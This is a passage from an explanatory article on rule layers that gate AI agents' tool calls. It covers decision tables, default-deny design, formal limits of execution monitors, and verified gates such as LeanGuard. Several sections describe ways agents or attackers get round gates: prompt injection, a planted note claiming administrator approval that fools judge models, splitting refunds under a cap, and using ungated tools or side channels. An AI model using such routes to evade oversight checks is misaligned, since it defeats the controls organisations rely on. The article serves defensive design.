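# Business Rule Systems as Runtime Guardrails for AI Agents

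## What business rule systems are and how a rule layer governs an AI agent

A business rule management system (BRMS) is software that stores, edits, tests, runs and logs an organisation's decision rules separately from the programs that use them. Banks and insurers were early buyers because much of their daily work is applying written criteria to applications and claims. A typical rule is short, such as "customers who spend more than $100 at one time receive a 10% discount". With a BRMS, pricing staff can read that rule, change the 10 to a 12 and test the result without anyone rewriting the web shop that applies it.

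Since 2025, developers have placed similar rules between AI agents and the systems that agents operate. An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out through external functions called tools, such as one that looks up an order or one that issues a refund. A tool call is a structured request to run a tool with particular arguments, such as an order number and an amount. A rule layer is a set of explicit rules, outside the model, that determine whether a proposed tool call may run. The gate is the component that intercepts the call and applies those rules before the tool runs.

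When a refund policy is written as rules, a compliance officer can read it line by line, which nobody can do with the billions of numbers inside a language model. It is less clear whether the rule layer holds the agent to the policy, and what happens when the agent meets a case that the rule writers did not foresee. Both depend on how the rules and the gate work.

### Why organisations moved rules out of program code

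In much older business software, the rules are written into the program. A refund limit might be coded in both the order system and the call centre's application, and also remembered by the employee who asked for it. *Business rules as the basis of an organization’s information systems* describes this as usual, with companies relying on rules that were implicit in code and in experts' heads and only patchily documented. When the limit changes, a programmer has to find every copy, and the manager who owns the policy has no way to check that the programmer succeeded.

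BRCommunity's *Business Rules, Business Processes, and Business Agility* says that accurately recovering business rules from old systems is virtually impossible because the code no longer shows what the business originally intended. It adds that projects that try this with automated tools seldom justify their time and cost. "Virtually impossible" may be overstated, since BRCommunity publishes for business rule practitioners and argues for their approach. Recovery is still hard, though, because code records what a program does but rarely why.

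Business Rules Group's *Business Rules Manifesto*, a two-page statement of principles, sets out the remedy these practitioners proposed. It treats rules as explicit constraints on behaviour, separate from the processes in which they apply, and calls for one cohesive body of rules enforced consistently across the organisation. It also calls for rules to be declarative, which means that they state what must hold ("no refund above $500") and leave open the steps a program takes to check it. The same rule can then apply to the web shop, the call centre and now an AI agent.

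A BRMS has three main parts. The repository stores the rules, their versions and a record of who changed what. The authoring tools let people write, test and compare rules, often in tables or restricted English. The runtime engine receives data about a case from an application, applies the current rules and returns a decision. IBM's *Overview* of its Decision Server product describes the same division. One component holds the repository and the web consoles where business users write and validate rules, and a separate execution server runs packages of rules, with one ruleset for each decision.

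IBM Redbooks, the company's series of technical guides, presents the direct participation of subject-matter experts as a main purpose of the product. Business users can freely combine terms from the existing vocabulary into rules, but they need a programmer when a rule requires a new concept, because somebody has to connect a phrase such as "order age" to a field in a database.

Business rule systems developed from decision tables and production systems. Decision tables came into business programming around 1960, and by 1962 General Electric was publishing manuals for TABSOL, a table-based language. Production systems came from artificial intelligence research. In a production system, an engine repeatedly looks for condition-action rules whose conditions match a store of facts, then carries out their actions. Pegasystems, Fair Isaac and ILOG were selling rule engines to businesses in the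 early 1990s, and vendors later added repositories and editors, which turned the engines into rule management systems.

### If-then rules, decision tables and hit policies

An if-then rule pairs a condition with an outcome, such as "if the order is more than 30 days old, deny the refund." The condition consists of one or more predicates, which are true-or-false tests over facts. A fact is a piece of data the engine may rely on, such as the purchase date in the order database. In many engines, the outcome of one rule can become a fact for another. For example, one rule classes a customer as "gold", and a second gives gold customers free shipping.

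A reader of 200 such rules, written as separate sentences, cannot easily see whether two of them conflict or whether some ordinary case is not covered. A decision table puts rules that share the same inputs into a grid, with a row for each rule, a column for each input, and a column for the outcome. A row matches a case when the case meets the conditions in all the row's input cells. A dash in a cell means that the input does not affect whether the row matches.

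Two rows may match the same case, so a table needs a convention for what it then returns. This convention is the hit policy. The most widely used definitions come from the Object Management Group (OMG), an industry standards consortium, whose common notation for decision tables first appeared in 2015. OMG's *Decision Model and Notation* (2026), or DMN, reached formal version 1.6 in September 2026. In version 1.5, of August 2024, OMG defines seven hit policies:

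| Hit policy | What the table returns when several rows match |
|---|---|
| Unique (the default) | The situation must not arise: rows may not overlap |
| Any | The shared outcome; if the rows disagree, the result is undefined |
| Priority | The outcome that stands highest in a ranked list |
| First | The outcome of the topmost matching row |
| Collect | All matching outcomes in arbitrary order, or their sum, count, minimum or maximum |
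| Rule order | All matching outcomes, in the order of the rows |
| Output order | All matching outcomes, in the order of a ranked list |

In a table that guards an action, an author using Priority can rank "deny" above "allow" so that the strictest matching row always determines the result, regardless of its position. Under First, moving a row can change decisions even if its wording stays the same. OMG advises against First because the meaning of each row depends on all the rows above it, which makes the table hard for people to check by hand.

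A hit policy does not determine the result when no row matches. In that case, under DMN 1.5, the table returns its default outcome if the author has set one, and otherwise returns null, meaning no value. Null is neither "allow" nor "deny", so the software that called the table has to handle it.

### A refund table

For example, a shop might use a decision table to decide refund requests by their amount and the age of the order. The table has three possible outcomes and no default outcome, and it uses the default hit policy.

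| Row | Amount | Order age | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to $100 | up to 30 days | allow |
| 2 | $100 to $500 | up to 30 days | ask a human |
| 3 | above $500 | – | deny |
| 4 | up to $400 | above 30 days | deny |

A customer asks for a $60 refund on an order placed 12 days ago. Row 1 matches on both inputs. The amount is too small for rows 2 and 3, and the order is too recent for row 4, so the table returns "allow". A second customer asks for $250 back on an order placed 45 days ago. Row 1 fits neither input, row 2 fits the amount but not the age, and row 3 applies only to larger amounts. Row 4 matches, so the table returns "deny". A shop manager with no programming training could predict both results from the table, although its four rows also contain a gap and an overlap that don't affect these two cases.

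In an ordinary deployment, the web shop would send the two inputs to the rule engine whenever a customer filled in the refund form, then act on the result.

### One refund call through a gate

Now suppose an AI agent handles the shop's customer messages and has a refund tool. The customer with the 45-day-old order writes that she bought a headset "about two weeks ago" and wants her $250 back.

The agent's model produces a proposal, in a fixed text format, to run the refund tool with her order number and the amount 250. The tool doesn't run until an ordinary program carries out the proposal.

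That program passes the request to the gate before it reaches the payment system. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, built this interception into a simulated airline's customer service by changing the function that dispatches tool calls. If their gate rejects a call, the tool's code doesn't run and the database doesn't change. A binding attaches each rule to particular tools. For example, the refund table is bound to the refund tool, while the order-lookup tool has no binding and runs freely. Interception protects only the routes it covers, so an agent that could also write directly to the payment database would bypass the gate. For this reason, security engineers have long insisted on checking every access, a principle called "complete mediation".

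Next the gate collects its facts. The call contains the amount but not the order's age, which the gate must get from a reliable source. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate that accepts facts only from the fields of real tool results and the user's own messages, never from the agent's statements. This guards against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent reads. A planted line such as "the user has approved this transfer" may mislead the model, and the model may repeat it, but the gate does not store the repetition as a fact. The customer's messages are a suitable source for things that only she can supply, such as her consent, but a poor one for the purchase date, which the order record holds. The gate therefore uses the 45 days from the record instead of her "about two weeks".

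Evaluation is then a plain computation. Reddy and colleagues define a gate as a function

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

and the version that Yu and colleagues use takes a tool, its arguments and the collected facts, and returns either ALLOW or BLOCK(r), where r is the rule responsible. No language model takes part, the same inputs always produce the same answer, and the computation takes microseconds. A rule in their system is a record with five fields: an identifier, a type, the tools it guards, a predicate, and the sentence of the written policy from which it comes. The airline sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", for example, becomes a prohibition on the flight-change tool with a predicate that tests whether the cabin is basic economy. Predicates come from a fixed list, 34 of them for three customer-service domains, which people prepare in advance.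 It is the old BRMS vocabulary again, with the same dependence on whoever maintains it.

For the headset, row 4 matches and the verdict is "deny". If the order had been 20 days old, row 2 would have matched and the verdict would have been "ask a human", which requires the gate to hold the call until an employee answers. Neither of the two research gates has this third verdict, but the confirmation rule of Yu and colleagues solves a similar problem. It blocks a change until the user agrees to it, and each agreement covers one attempt. If the change fails, the agent needs new consent to try again, because an agent that retries on its own can end up making a very different call from the one the user had in mind. An employee's approval of a $250 refund should likewise cover only that call.

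The gate also writes a log entry. To be useful to an auditor, the entry should record the tool and its arguments, the facts and their sources, the matching row, the verdict and the version of the table in force. DMN tables can also hold the reason for each row in annotation columns. The engine ignores these columns when it computes a result, but OMG notes that software may use them for auditing and logging. In the refund table, such a column could hold the paragraph of the shop's policy behind each row.

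Finally, the agent receives an error message instead of a tool result. In the design of Yu and colleagues, the message names the rule and quotes its policy sentence. The model processes this like any other input and continues. It may explain the 30-day limit to the customer and offer a repair under warranty. It may also get stuck. On one airline task, Reddy and colleagues saw the agent run into the same refusal repeatedly and fail all five attempts. The agent could also still wrongly promise the customer the $250, because a gate on the refund tool does not check the agent's messages.

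### A policy in the prompt and a second model as judge

The simplest alternative is to put the refund policy into the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation starts. This takes almost no work and covers anything that language can express, including advice for unusual cases. But the prompt can't block a mistaken action by the model, so the consequences depend on the tool. Some tools check the policy themselves and return an error. Others, which Reddy and colleagues call policy-permissive, run any well-formed request, so a forbidden cancellation looks exactly like a proper one. In their airline tests, 78% of the failures of gpt-4o-mini, a low-cost model, left the database in a wrong state without a single tool error.

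Yu and colleagues counted violations directly. Their agent ran on an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters and had the airline's policy in its prompt, and 234 of its 353 state-changing calls (66.3%) broke a clause of that policy. The rate falls to 36.8% under a more lenient reading of the clause on customer confirmation, which lets one confirmation cover a batch of changes. Both models are also weak by the standards of late 2026, so the rates are little guide to how a leading model would behave with the same prompt. Reddy and colleagues did not try a more forceful prompt, so it is unclear how many of the failures better wording would have prevented. Both studies kept the policy in the prompt when they added the gate.

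A second model can also act as a judge that reads the conversation and the proposed call, then decides whether the call complies. A judge can apply a clause such as "make an exception for customers with a reasonable complaint", whereas a gate needs policies that software can decide from the call's arguments and the recorded state. But every check takes time and costs money. Yu and colleagues rebuilt PolicyGuard, a system in which a language model reads the full dialogue before each state-changing call. Over 250 airline simulations, their version made 347 extra model calls and lengthened the average run by 74%.

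Reddy and colleagues also object in principle to using a model as a judge, because its output varies too, so an organisation that doesn't trust the first model to comply has to trust the second. They did not run a judge for comparison. Their argument has some force for a refund limit, where the right answer follows from two numbers, but less for clauses that need interpretation. Consistency doesn't guarantee correctness in either case, since a badly written rule gives the same wrong answer every time.

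### Default deny and default allow

Suppose the agent calls a tool for store credit, and nobody has written a rule about store credit. The gate refuses the call under default deny and lets it run under default allow.

A coverage gap is a case or clause for which the rule layer has no working rule. With default allow, the policy goes unenforced there, and the gap may stay hidden because nothing visibly fails. With default deny, the gap stops the task. Customers complain and somebody notices, but until then the agent cannot do legitimate work, and if the gate refuses even harmless lookup tools, the agent is useless. A compromise is to set the default to allow for read-only tools and to deny for tools that change data.

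The default is often a by-product of how someone wrote the code. The refund table returns null when no row matches. A programmer who writes "block the call if the outcome is deny" has built default allow, since null is not "deny". One who writes "run the call only if the outcome is allow" has built default deny. Both gates handle a plain "allow" or "deny" the same way, so tests on ordinary cases will not reveal the difference. An author can remove the ambiguity by giving the table an explicit default outcome, and "ask a human" is a natural choice.

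When a fact is missing, the way a rule is written can determine whether a call goes through. Yu and colleagues use two types of rule. A precondition blocks a call unless its condition is true, and a prohibition blocks a call if its condition is true. "A refund requires an order at most 30 days old" and "refunds on orders older than 30 days are forbidden" have the same effect when the order's age is available. If the age is missing, the precondition blocks the refund, but the prohibition lets it through. They therefore prefer preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorisation. Their system still allows calls by default to tools without any rule, because it must name a rule for every call it blocks.

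Reddy and colleagues chose default allow, so a call runs unless one of their four gates rejects it. If a gate crashes, the system records the error and lets the call proceed. They did this so that bugs in the gates would not block legitimate calls, which is sensible for an experiment on a simulated airline. A shop whose refund tool pays out real money might well prefer that a crashed gate block refunds.

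### How an agent differs from an ordinary application

Conventional business rules rely on a known application to supply fixed inputs, a condition so familiar that rule authors seldom mention it. The developers of the web shop decided when it checks the refund table and which database fields supply the amount and the age. The shop checks the table once for each form, and if the result is "deny", it shows a message and stops. Testers can therefore cover every kind of input the table will receive.

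An agent chooses its own actions and arguments. Row 2 would send a request for $450 on a 10-day-old order to an employee, but the agent might instead propose five refunds of $90 on the same order, each of which matches row 1. It could do this without bad intent, since the refusal message may have mentioned the limit or the customer may have suggested the split. The table has no column for the sum already refunded because the web shop's form allowed only one request per order. The agent could also use the store-credit tool, which has no binding, or take an amount from an email that an outsider wrote.

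The rules also decide less when they govern an agent. In the web shop, the table produces the decision and the application carries it out. With an agent, the table can only block or allow a call, and the model chooses among the calls the rules allow. If the agent confuses two customers and proposes a $60 refund on the wrong order, and that order is 12 days old, the amount and the age both satisfy row 1 and the payment goes through.

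## Formal results on what a rule layer can enforce

A gate handles one proposed call at a time. It has a record of what has already happened and can refuse the next step, but it cannot make the agent do anything. Firewalls and operating system access controls work the same way, so computer scientists were proving theorems about which policies such devices can and cannot enforce long before language models could call tools.

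### Safety properties and execution monitors

The theory describes a run of a system as a trace, a sequence of events such as "look up the order, refund $60, send an email". A policy divides traces into those that comply and those that don't. It is a safety property if every violating trace has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, that no later events can make compliant. "Never refund more than $100 on one order" is a safety property because the violation is complete as soon as the total passes $100. "Send nothing after the customer revokes access" is another. Even a rule about the colour of invoices can be a safety property, since the term has little to do with danger.

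The policy "every complaint eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because no finite record can prove a violation. Even if a complaint has gone unanswered for a year, an answer tomorrow would still satisfy the policy. Adding a 24-hour deadline makes it a safety property, because a complaint still unanswered after 24 hours proves a violation.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) proves that execution monitors can enforce only safety properties. An execution monitor watches a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break the policy, without analysing the code or predicting later steps. This definition implies three conditions on an enforceable policy. The monitor judges each run by itself, so whether a run satisfies the policy must not depend on other runs. The monitor cannot see future steps, so it must stop an unacceptable partial run at once,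 and the policy must not allow later steps to make that run acceptable. The monitor must also be able to reject any violating run after finitely many steps. A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property.

The condition about single runs excludes some important policies, such as "the agent's emails must reveal nothing about a customer's medical file". Whether an email reveals something depends partly on what the agent would have written if the file had been different, which a single run can't show. A monitor can enforce a stricter policy instead. Schneider gives the example of an automaton with two states, "no file read" and "file read", that refuses every send operation in the second state. This prevents the leak, but it also blocks every harmless email the agent might have sent after opening the file.

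A rule layer cannot enforce some safety properties either. It cannot enforce the 24-hour deadline, for example, because refusing tool calls does not stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin et al., 2012) refined the theory to separate actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

*Edit automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that are more powerful than Schneider's because they can suppress an action or insert one on the program's behalf. An edit automaton can hold back a payment, wait for a confirmation and then release both, which lets it enforce some policies that are not safety properties. A gate in front of an agent can do this only if the action can be delayed.

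### The enforceability theorem

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, adapted these results to agents whose actions are irreversible. In his model, a gate receives the history of actions already carried out, the proposed action and the answers to a fixed set of predicates. It returns "allow", "block" or a substitute action before anything takes effect. He defines two requirements:

- A gate is sound if the actions carried out never form a bad prefix, whatever sequence of calls the agent proposes.
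- A gate is transparent if it lets every action through unchanged whenever the proposed sequence complies with the policy.

Each requirement is trivial to meet on its own, since a gate that blocks everything is sound and one that allows everything is transparent. A gate that meets both is effective.

Theorem 1 assumes that the predicates always give the right answer and that the policy permits at least one trace. Under these assumptions, a deterministic gate can effectively enforce the policy if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise the policy's good prefixes, which are the finite histories that do not yet contain a violation. In Ray's model, the memory consists of a finite set of states, a limited number of registers for values such as a customer's identifier, and counters, with a separate counter for each recipient or order if the policy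 needs it.

One direction of the proof constructs the gate from an automaton that recognises the good prefixes. The gate runs this automaton alongside the agent and computes the state each proposed action would lead to. If that state is bad, the gate blocks the action and the automaton stays in its current state. Otherwise the action runs and the automaton advances. The history therefore never becomes bad, which makes the gate sound. A compliant sequence has only good prefixes, so the gate never blocks any of it, which makes the gate transparent.

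The other direction is a proof by contradiction. Suppose an effective gate exists for a policy that is not a safety property. Then some trace x violates the policy even though every prefix of x can be extended to a compliant trace. For any action t in x, let z be a compliant trace that agrees with x up to and including t. Because the gate is transparent, it must allow t in z. The gate is deterministic, and the history and proposed action are the same in x, so it allows t there too. By induction, the gate allows all of x, so it is not sound.

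It remains to show that the gate's memory can recognise the good prefixes. The gate itself can serve as the recogniser, processing any finite history and rejecting it at the first action the gate does not allow. Because the gate is both sound and transparent, the histories it accepts are exactly the good prefixes.

Ray credits the underlying theory to earlier work. Soundness is useful for agents because it covers every possible sequence of proposals, including those from an agent that an attacker has taken over or that changes tactics after a refusal. People writing an exact rule therefore do not have to predict the agent's behaviour.

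### A spending cap

Suppose a customer has a budget of $100 and the agent has already spent $60 of it. The gate keeps a running total s and, for a proposed amount v, tests whether s + v ≤ 100. If the agent proposes $70, the sum is 130 and the gate blocks the call. The total stays at 60 because no money has moved. If the agent then proposes $40, the sum is exactly 100, so the call runs and the total becomes 100. The gate then blocks any further spending.

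The same kind of counter limits the agent that split a $450 refund into five refunds of $90, each of which the refund table allowed. With a running total and a cap of $100 per order, the gate allows the first $90 refund and blocks the other four.

Ray's example caps the transfers to each recipient on each day. The gate keeps a counter for every pair of recipient and date, and the date has to come from a clock that the agent cannot influence. Each new date starts a new counter at zero, so nothing has to be reset. An agent could still send the full amount to each of ten recipients without breaking this rule, so an organisation that wants to limit the overall total needs another counter.

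The gate could also change the $70 to $40 instead of refusing the call. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), the source of the budget figures, presents a search program for such repairs. The program tries small edits to a refused call and returns one only with a machine-checked proof that the policy admits the edited call. Sankar and colleagues ran it on recorded refusals, not on live agents. Ray proves that substitution does not add to the policies a gate can effectively enforce, though it can make a refusal less disruptive. The smaller amount also has to be useful, and $40 towards a $70 bill may not be.

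### Why a gate cannot guarantee a later confirmation

The policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is not a safety property. A run in which the agent pays and then does nothing forever violates it, but that run has no bad prefix, because a confirmation could still arrive however long the agent has been idle.

The difficulty appears at the first payment. If the gate allows it, the agent may never confirm, and the payment cannot be reversed. If the gate blocks it, it blocks the first step of "pay, confirm", which complies with the policy. The gate must allow or block the payment before the agent has either confirmed or failed to confirm. Substituting another action does not help, because an equivalent payment raises the same problem and a different action alters a compliant run.

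An edit automaton would hold the payment in a buffer until the confirmation came. Ray excludes this because his gates act on calls that take effect at once. If a shop can queue payments and release them later, though, the queued request is reversible and the automaton can buffer it. Buffering still fails when the agent needs the result of the payment, such as a receipt number, to write the confirmation.

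Often the simplest remedy is to change the policy. "No payment without a prior confirmation" is a safety property, and so is "after a payment, the next action must be its confirmation". The second is close to an example in Schneider's article, in which a seller who has received payment may do nothing except deliver the service. His monitor can block any other action, but the seller can still stop without delivering what the customer paid for.

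Customer-service policies contain many duties of this sort, such as telling the customer about a fee or passing a complaint to a supervisor. A gate can make a later action depend on the duty, for instance by refusing a booking until the agent has sent the fee notice. If the agent ends the conversation without sending the notice or attempting the booking, the gate receives no call that it could refuse.

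### Predicates that need a fallible judge

Arithmetic can produce a spending total, but it cannot determine whether an email contains personal data. An email may identify a patient by her job and village without naming her, and software usually needs a trained classifier or a language model to detect this. The classifier or model returns a score, and the gate blocks the email if the score reaches a threshold. Theorem 1 assumes that the resulting classification is correct, so it no longer gives a guarantee about personal data.

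A judge can make two errors. It can miss a violation, or it can raise a false alarm that blocks a legitimate action. Lowering the threshold reduces the misses and increases the false blocks. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 1% are violations, and the judge misses 5% of the violations and flags 2% of the legitimate actions:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 95 | 5 | 100 |
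| Legitimate actions | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

The gate lets through 5 violations and blocks 293 actions, 198 of which are legitimate. About two thirds of its blocks are therefore mistakes, even though both error rates look small, because legitimate actions far outnumber violations. An employee who reviews the blocks will mostly see false alarms and may start approving the blocked actions without reading them.

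For a fixed stream of proposals, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, gives the best possible tradeoff between missed violations and false blocks. The optimal gate blocks the actions whose observed features are most typical of violations relative to legitimate actions. For any tolerated miss rate, no other rule that uses the same information has fewer false blocks, even if it combines several judges. Better information can improve the tradeoff, so a judge that also receives the list of approved recipients may do better than one that reads only the email.

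The error rates of real judges vary widely. On 60 hand-labelled actions, Ray found that a judge with seven billion parameters missed 6.4% of violations and blocked 3% of legitimate actions, close to the rates in the table. He then tested 23 judges on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks and prompt-injection attacks. One mid-sized judge, with its threshold set for a 10% miss rate, missed 1% of the violations but blocked 78% of the legitimate requests. The test was harsh because the judges saw only the text of each instruction, and whether an instruction is a violation often depends on whether it came from the user or an attacker.

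An organisation can choose the threshold from examples of past violations so that the expected miss rate stays below a target. With n examples, Ray's procedure sets the threshold at the score in position ⌊(n + 1) × target⌋, counting from the lowest. A 5% target requires at least 19 examples. With fewer, the position is zero and the procedure blocks everything, which meets the target but makes the agent useless. The guarantee requires future violations to resemble past ones statistically, so it doesn't cover new kinds of violation.

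An attacker can also manipulate the judge directly. When Ray added a short note to the text the judges read, claiming prior approval from an administrator, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. The same note would not affect the spending cap, which uses only the amount and the total.

Blocking also changes what the agent proposes next, so a log of an agent running without a gate cannot show how well a gate would work. Ray proves this with two hypothetical systems that behave identically until a gate blocks an action. One then gives up, while the other tries a new violation. Their logs without a gate and the judge's error rates are the same, but the second system needs more interventions to keep it safe.

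Ray also ran an agent with and without gates. In 949 simulated tasks under attack, a strict gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4. It also blocked 78% of all calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. He then repeated the 389 tasks in which attacks had sometimes succeeded, comparing each task with and without the gate. In this comparison, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it. Ray takes these five as proof that blocking can divert an agent into a different attack. The evidence is weaker than that, because some of the five may be ordinary variation between runs. Without any gate, successful attacks fell from 45 in the first run to 38 in the repeat.

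When the predicates are exact, these reactions cannot make the gate unsound, because soundness holds for every sequence of proposals. They can still waste time and reduce the number of tasks completed.

### LeanGuard's admission rule

The enforceability theorem shows that a correct gate exists for certain policies, but not that the program an organisation has installed is such a gate. Sankar and colleagues addressed this with LeanGuard, a gate written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs.

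A LeanGuard policy has three types of rule. A permit places a call in an authorised class. A requirement adds a condition that must hold, and a prohibition rules the call out. The context c consists of the proposed call, the facts about the environment and the history so far. LeanGuard then applies this formula:

allow(c) ⇔ (at least one applicable permit holds in c)
∧ (every applicable requirement holds in c)
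∧ (no applicable prohibition holds in c)
∧ (evaluation produces no error)

The first line gives default deny, because a call with no permit fails it. The next two prevent a broad permit from overriding a narrow restriction. The last blocks a refund when the order's age is missing, which a plain prohibition on old orders would allow. LeanGuard treats the missing age as an error, and the gate refuses the call.

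Rules can refer to the past in three ways: something held at the previous relevant event, something happened at least once, or something has held ever since an earlier event. For example, a rule can require the agent to read an order's status before changing the order. Because all three depend only on past events, the gate can evaluate them when the call arrives.

LeanGuard's soundness theorem covers every policy and context. If the program returns "allow", the context satisfies the formula. Sankar and colleagues used temporal logic to define what satisfying the formula means, separately from the program. Without a separate definition, the theorem would be circular because it would only compare the program with itself. They also proved that the program and the definition agree on every history. Lean checks these proofs when someone builds the policy, so they add no work to individual calls.

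The theorem therefore excludes one source of failure, a program that misapplies its own rules. In the customer-service tests, the system carried out no call that the policy denied, as the design guarantees. This result does not show whether the policy denied the right calls.

### Assumptions and unanticipated inputs

To extend the theorem's guarantee to a real shop, Sankar and colleagues assume that the facts match reality, that every consequential call passes through the gate, and that the rules express the intended policy. Their proof doesn't cover how the software turns a conversation into recorded consent. If the software misreads "let me think about it" as a yes, the gate will find a confirmation on file even though the customer never gave one. Schneider adds that the monitored program must not be able to alter the monitor. An agent may be able to do so if it can run commands on the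 machine where the gate stores its counters.

An input that nobody anticipated can break any of these assumptions, or none:

| What happens | Assumption that fails | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The order record has no date | None | The gate reports an error and refuses the refund |
| The courier marks a lost parcel as delivered | Facts match reality | The gate applies the right rule to a false fact |
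| The agent finds a script that writes to the payment database | Every call passes through the gate | The gate never receives the call |
| The agent gives store credit, which has a permit but no cap | Rules express the policy | The gate allows the call |

Default deny blocks unfamiliar tools, and LeanGuard also blocks general shell commands because it cannot determine their effects in advance. Neither measure blocks an unfamiliar use of a tool that the rules already permit.

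For this reason, a case the rule writers did not foresee most often breaks the assumption about the rules themselves, at least where the facts are sound and the gate covers every route. The gate evaluates each rule correctly but returns an answer the organisation would not have wanted. In the customer-service tests, a model acting as judge criticised 182 allowed calls, 69 of which concerned behaviour for which LeanGuard's policy had no rule, such as handing a customer over to a human too early. The judge was sometimes wrong, so not all of the 69 were real violations.

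The gap can also lie in the definition of a single predicate. Schneider notes that his rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if "send" covers every way the program can send one, including obscure ones. An agent may be able to send a message without the email tool, by writing to a shared calendar or putting text into a web address. A proof about the gate won't find such an omission, because it takes the definition of "send" as given. Schneider recommends looking for these errors by deriving consequences from the formal policy, trying it on particular scenarios and running it as a prototype, then comparing the results with what people meant.

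## Checking rules, simulating changes and auditing decisions

Schneider's recommendation to derive consequences from a policy is practical when the policy is a set of explicit rules, because each rule has a fixed meaning that software can process. A program can search the refund table for missing cases before any agent uses it. It can also apply a changed table to last month's requests and count the decisions that differ, or recompute a disputed decision a year later and get the same answer. Much less of this is possible with a language model, because nobody can locate the refund limit in its weights. Testers have to run the model on sample conversations and infer how it would behave in others.

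### Overlaps and gaps in a decision table

The refund table has two inputs, so it can be drawn as a graph with the amount on the horizontal axis and the order's age on the vertical axis. Each row covers a rectangle on the graph. Row 1 covers amounts up to $100 and ages up to 30 days, and row 3 covers everything to the right of $500 because the dash in its age column allows any age. Two rows overlap if their rectangles share a point, and any point that no rectangle covers is a gap in the table.

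Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues (2018), in *Semantics, Analysis and Simplification of DMN Decision Tables*, used this picture to analyse DMN tables with any number of columns. With three inputs each row becomes a box, and with more it becomes a higher-dimensional box. Text columns fit in too, since each value can have its own stretch of an axis, such as 0 to 1 for "refinancing" and 1 to 2 for "card payoff". The method works because DMN's simple expression language lets a cell compare one input only with fixed values. A condition such as "the refund is no larger than the price paid" compares two inputs, so its region has a slanted edge and is not a box.

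Two boxes overlap only if their ranges overlap in every column. The program finds all overlapping pairs, combines them into the largest groups in which every row overlaps every other, and reports each group once. In the refund table, row 4 overlaps neither row 1 nor row 2 because it shares amounts with them but not ages. Rows 1 and 2 cover the same ages and share one amount, $100. A $100 refund on a 10-day-old order therefore matches both rows, which the table's Unique hit policy forbids. The overlap has no width on the graph, but a shop with round prices will often encounter it. Changing row 2 to "above $100" removes the overlap.

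Under other hit policies, overlapping rows may be harmless, as they are under Any when their outputs agree. Under Priority or First, a broad row can completely cover a narrower one that ranks below it. The narrower row then never takes effect, although a reader of the table would assume it does.

To find gaps, the program moves an imaginary line along one axis and stops wherever a box begins or ends. Between two stops the set of boxes that the line crosses doesn't change, so the program only has to check whether those boxes cover the whole of the next axis. For the refund table, a sweep along the amounts gives four strips:

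| Amount | Rows the line crosses | Order ages without a row |
|---|---|---|
| up to $100 | 1 and 4 | none |
| $100 to $400 | 2 and 4 | none |
| above $400, up to $500 | 2 | above 30 days |
| above $500 | 3 | none |

A request for $450 on a 45-day-old order falls into the gap. The table returns null, and whether the refund goes through depends on how the gate handles null. The shop probably meant to deny the request, since row 4 denies smaller refunds on old orders and row 3 denies all larger ones. Changing row 4 to "up to $500" would close the gap. But the program can only find the missing case. It can't determine what the policy's owner intended, and the owner may have wanted an employee to review such requests.

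With more columns, the program repeats the sweep inside each strip, one column at a time. Calvanese and colleagues tested how long this takes on tables made from 235,629 loans issued through LendingClub, an online lending marketplace. They trained decision trees to predict each loan's credit grade and turned every path through a tree into a row. The resulting tables had no gaps or overlaps, so the researchers widened or narrowed one cell in 10% of the rows to create some. Both searches ran on one core of a laptop processor:

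| Size of table | Search for overlaps | Search for gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,492 rows, 3 columns | 1.3 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| 1,496 rows, 7 columns | 13 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 1,484 rows, 11 columns | 93 seconds | 65 seconds |
| 1,514 rows, 15 columns | 196 seconds | 705 seconds |

The search for overlaps was much faster than in the group's earlier conference paper, *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2016), where it took 24.5 seconds for the three-column table. More columns and more errors still slow both searches down. With errors in 15% of the rows, the 1,500-row tables with 11 or more columns took over an hour. Few people would maintain a table of that size by hand, and the time is negligible for one like the shop's.

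A long error report can be a greater obstacle. For the largest table, the program listed 371 groups of overlapping rows. When the researchers imitated the output of Signavio, a commercial table editor, they got 1,152,632 entries, because that format lists every subset of a group and may repeat the same pair. All these errors were artificial, so the experiment shows that software can find gaps and overlaps quickly, but it doesn't show how common such errors are in businesses' tables.

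### Inputs that the table does not declare

A table with p rows and m input columns is complete if the following holds:

for all values x₁, …, xₘ: row 1 matches, or row 2 matches, …, or row p matches

The formula has variables only for the table's columns. Suppose the shop has corrected both errors in its table and starts selling in Britain. The agent proposes a refund of 90 pounds on a recent order. The amount column holds numbers without a currency, so row 1 matches and the gate allows the refund, although 90 pounds is worth more than $100. The analysis still reports that the table is complete because the formula has no variable for currency.

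Somebody must first notice that the currency matters. Adding a currency column then helps only if the author fills it in carefully. If the author enters "dollars" in the existing rows, the analysis reports every refund in pounds as a gap. If the author enters a dash to save time, the rows match any currency and the analysis reports no problem.

A column's range can cause a similar problem. A refund of minus $50 satisfies "up to $100", so row 1 allows it unless the author has restricted the column to positive amounts. A web form would normally reject a negative amount before it reached the table, but an agent fills in the arguments itself. The effect of a negative refund depends on the payment tool.

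The analysis does not cover a new store-credit tool, because the table is bound to the refund tool and store-credit calls never reach it. Comparing the agent's list of tools with the list of bindings is a much simpler check and would find the omission, but it would not show what the store-credit rule should be.

*Semantic DMN* (Calvanese, Montali and colleagues, 2019) extends the formal analysis to include background knowledge that isn't in the decision table. This can make the analysis more realistic, but people still have to write that knowledge down.

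### Solver-based analysis of permissions

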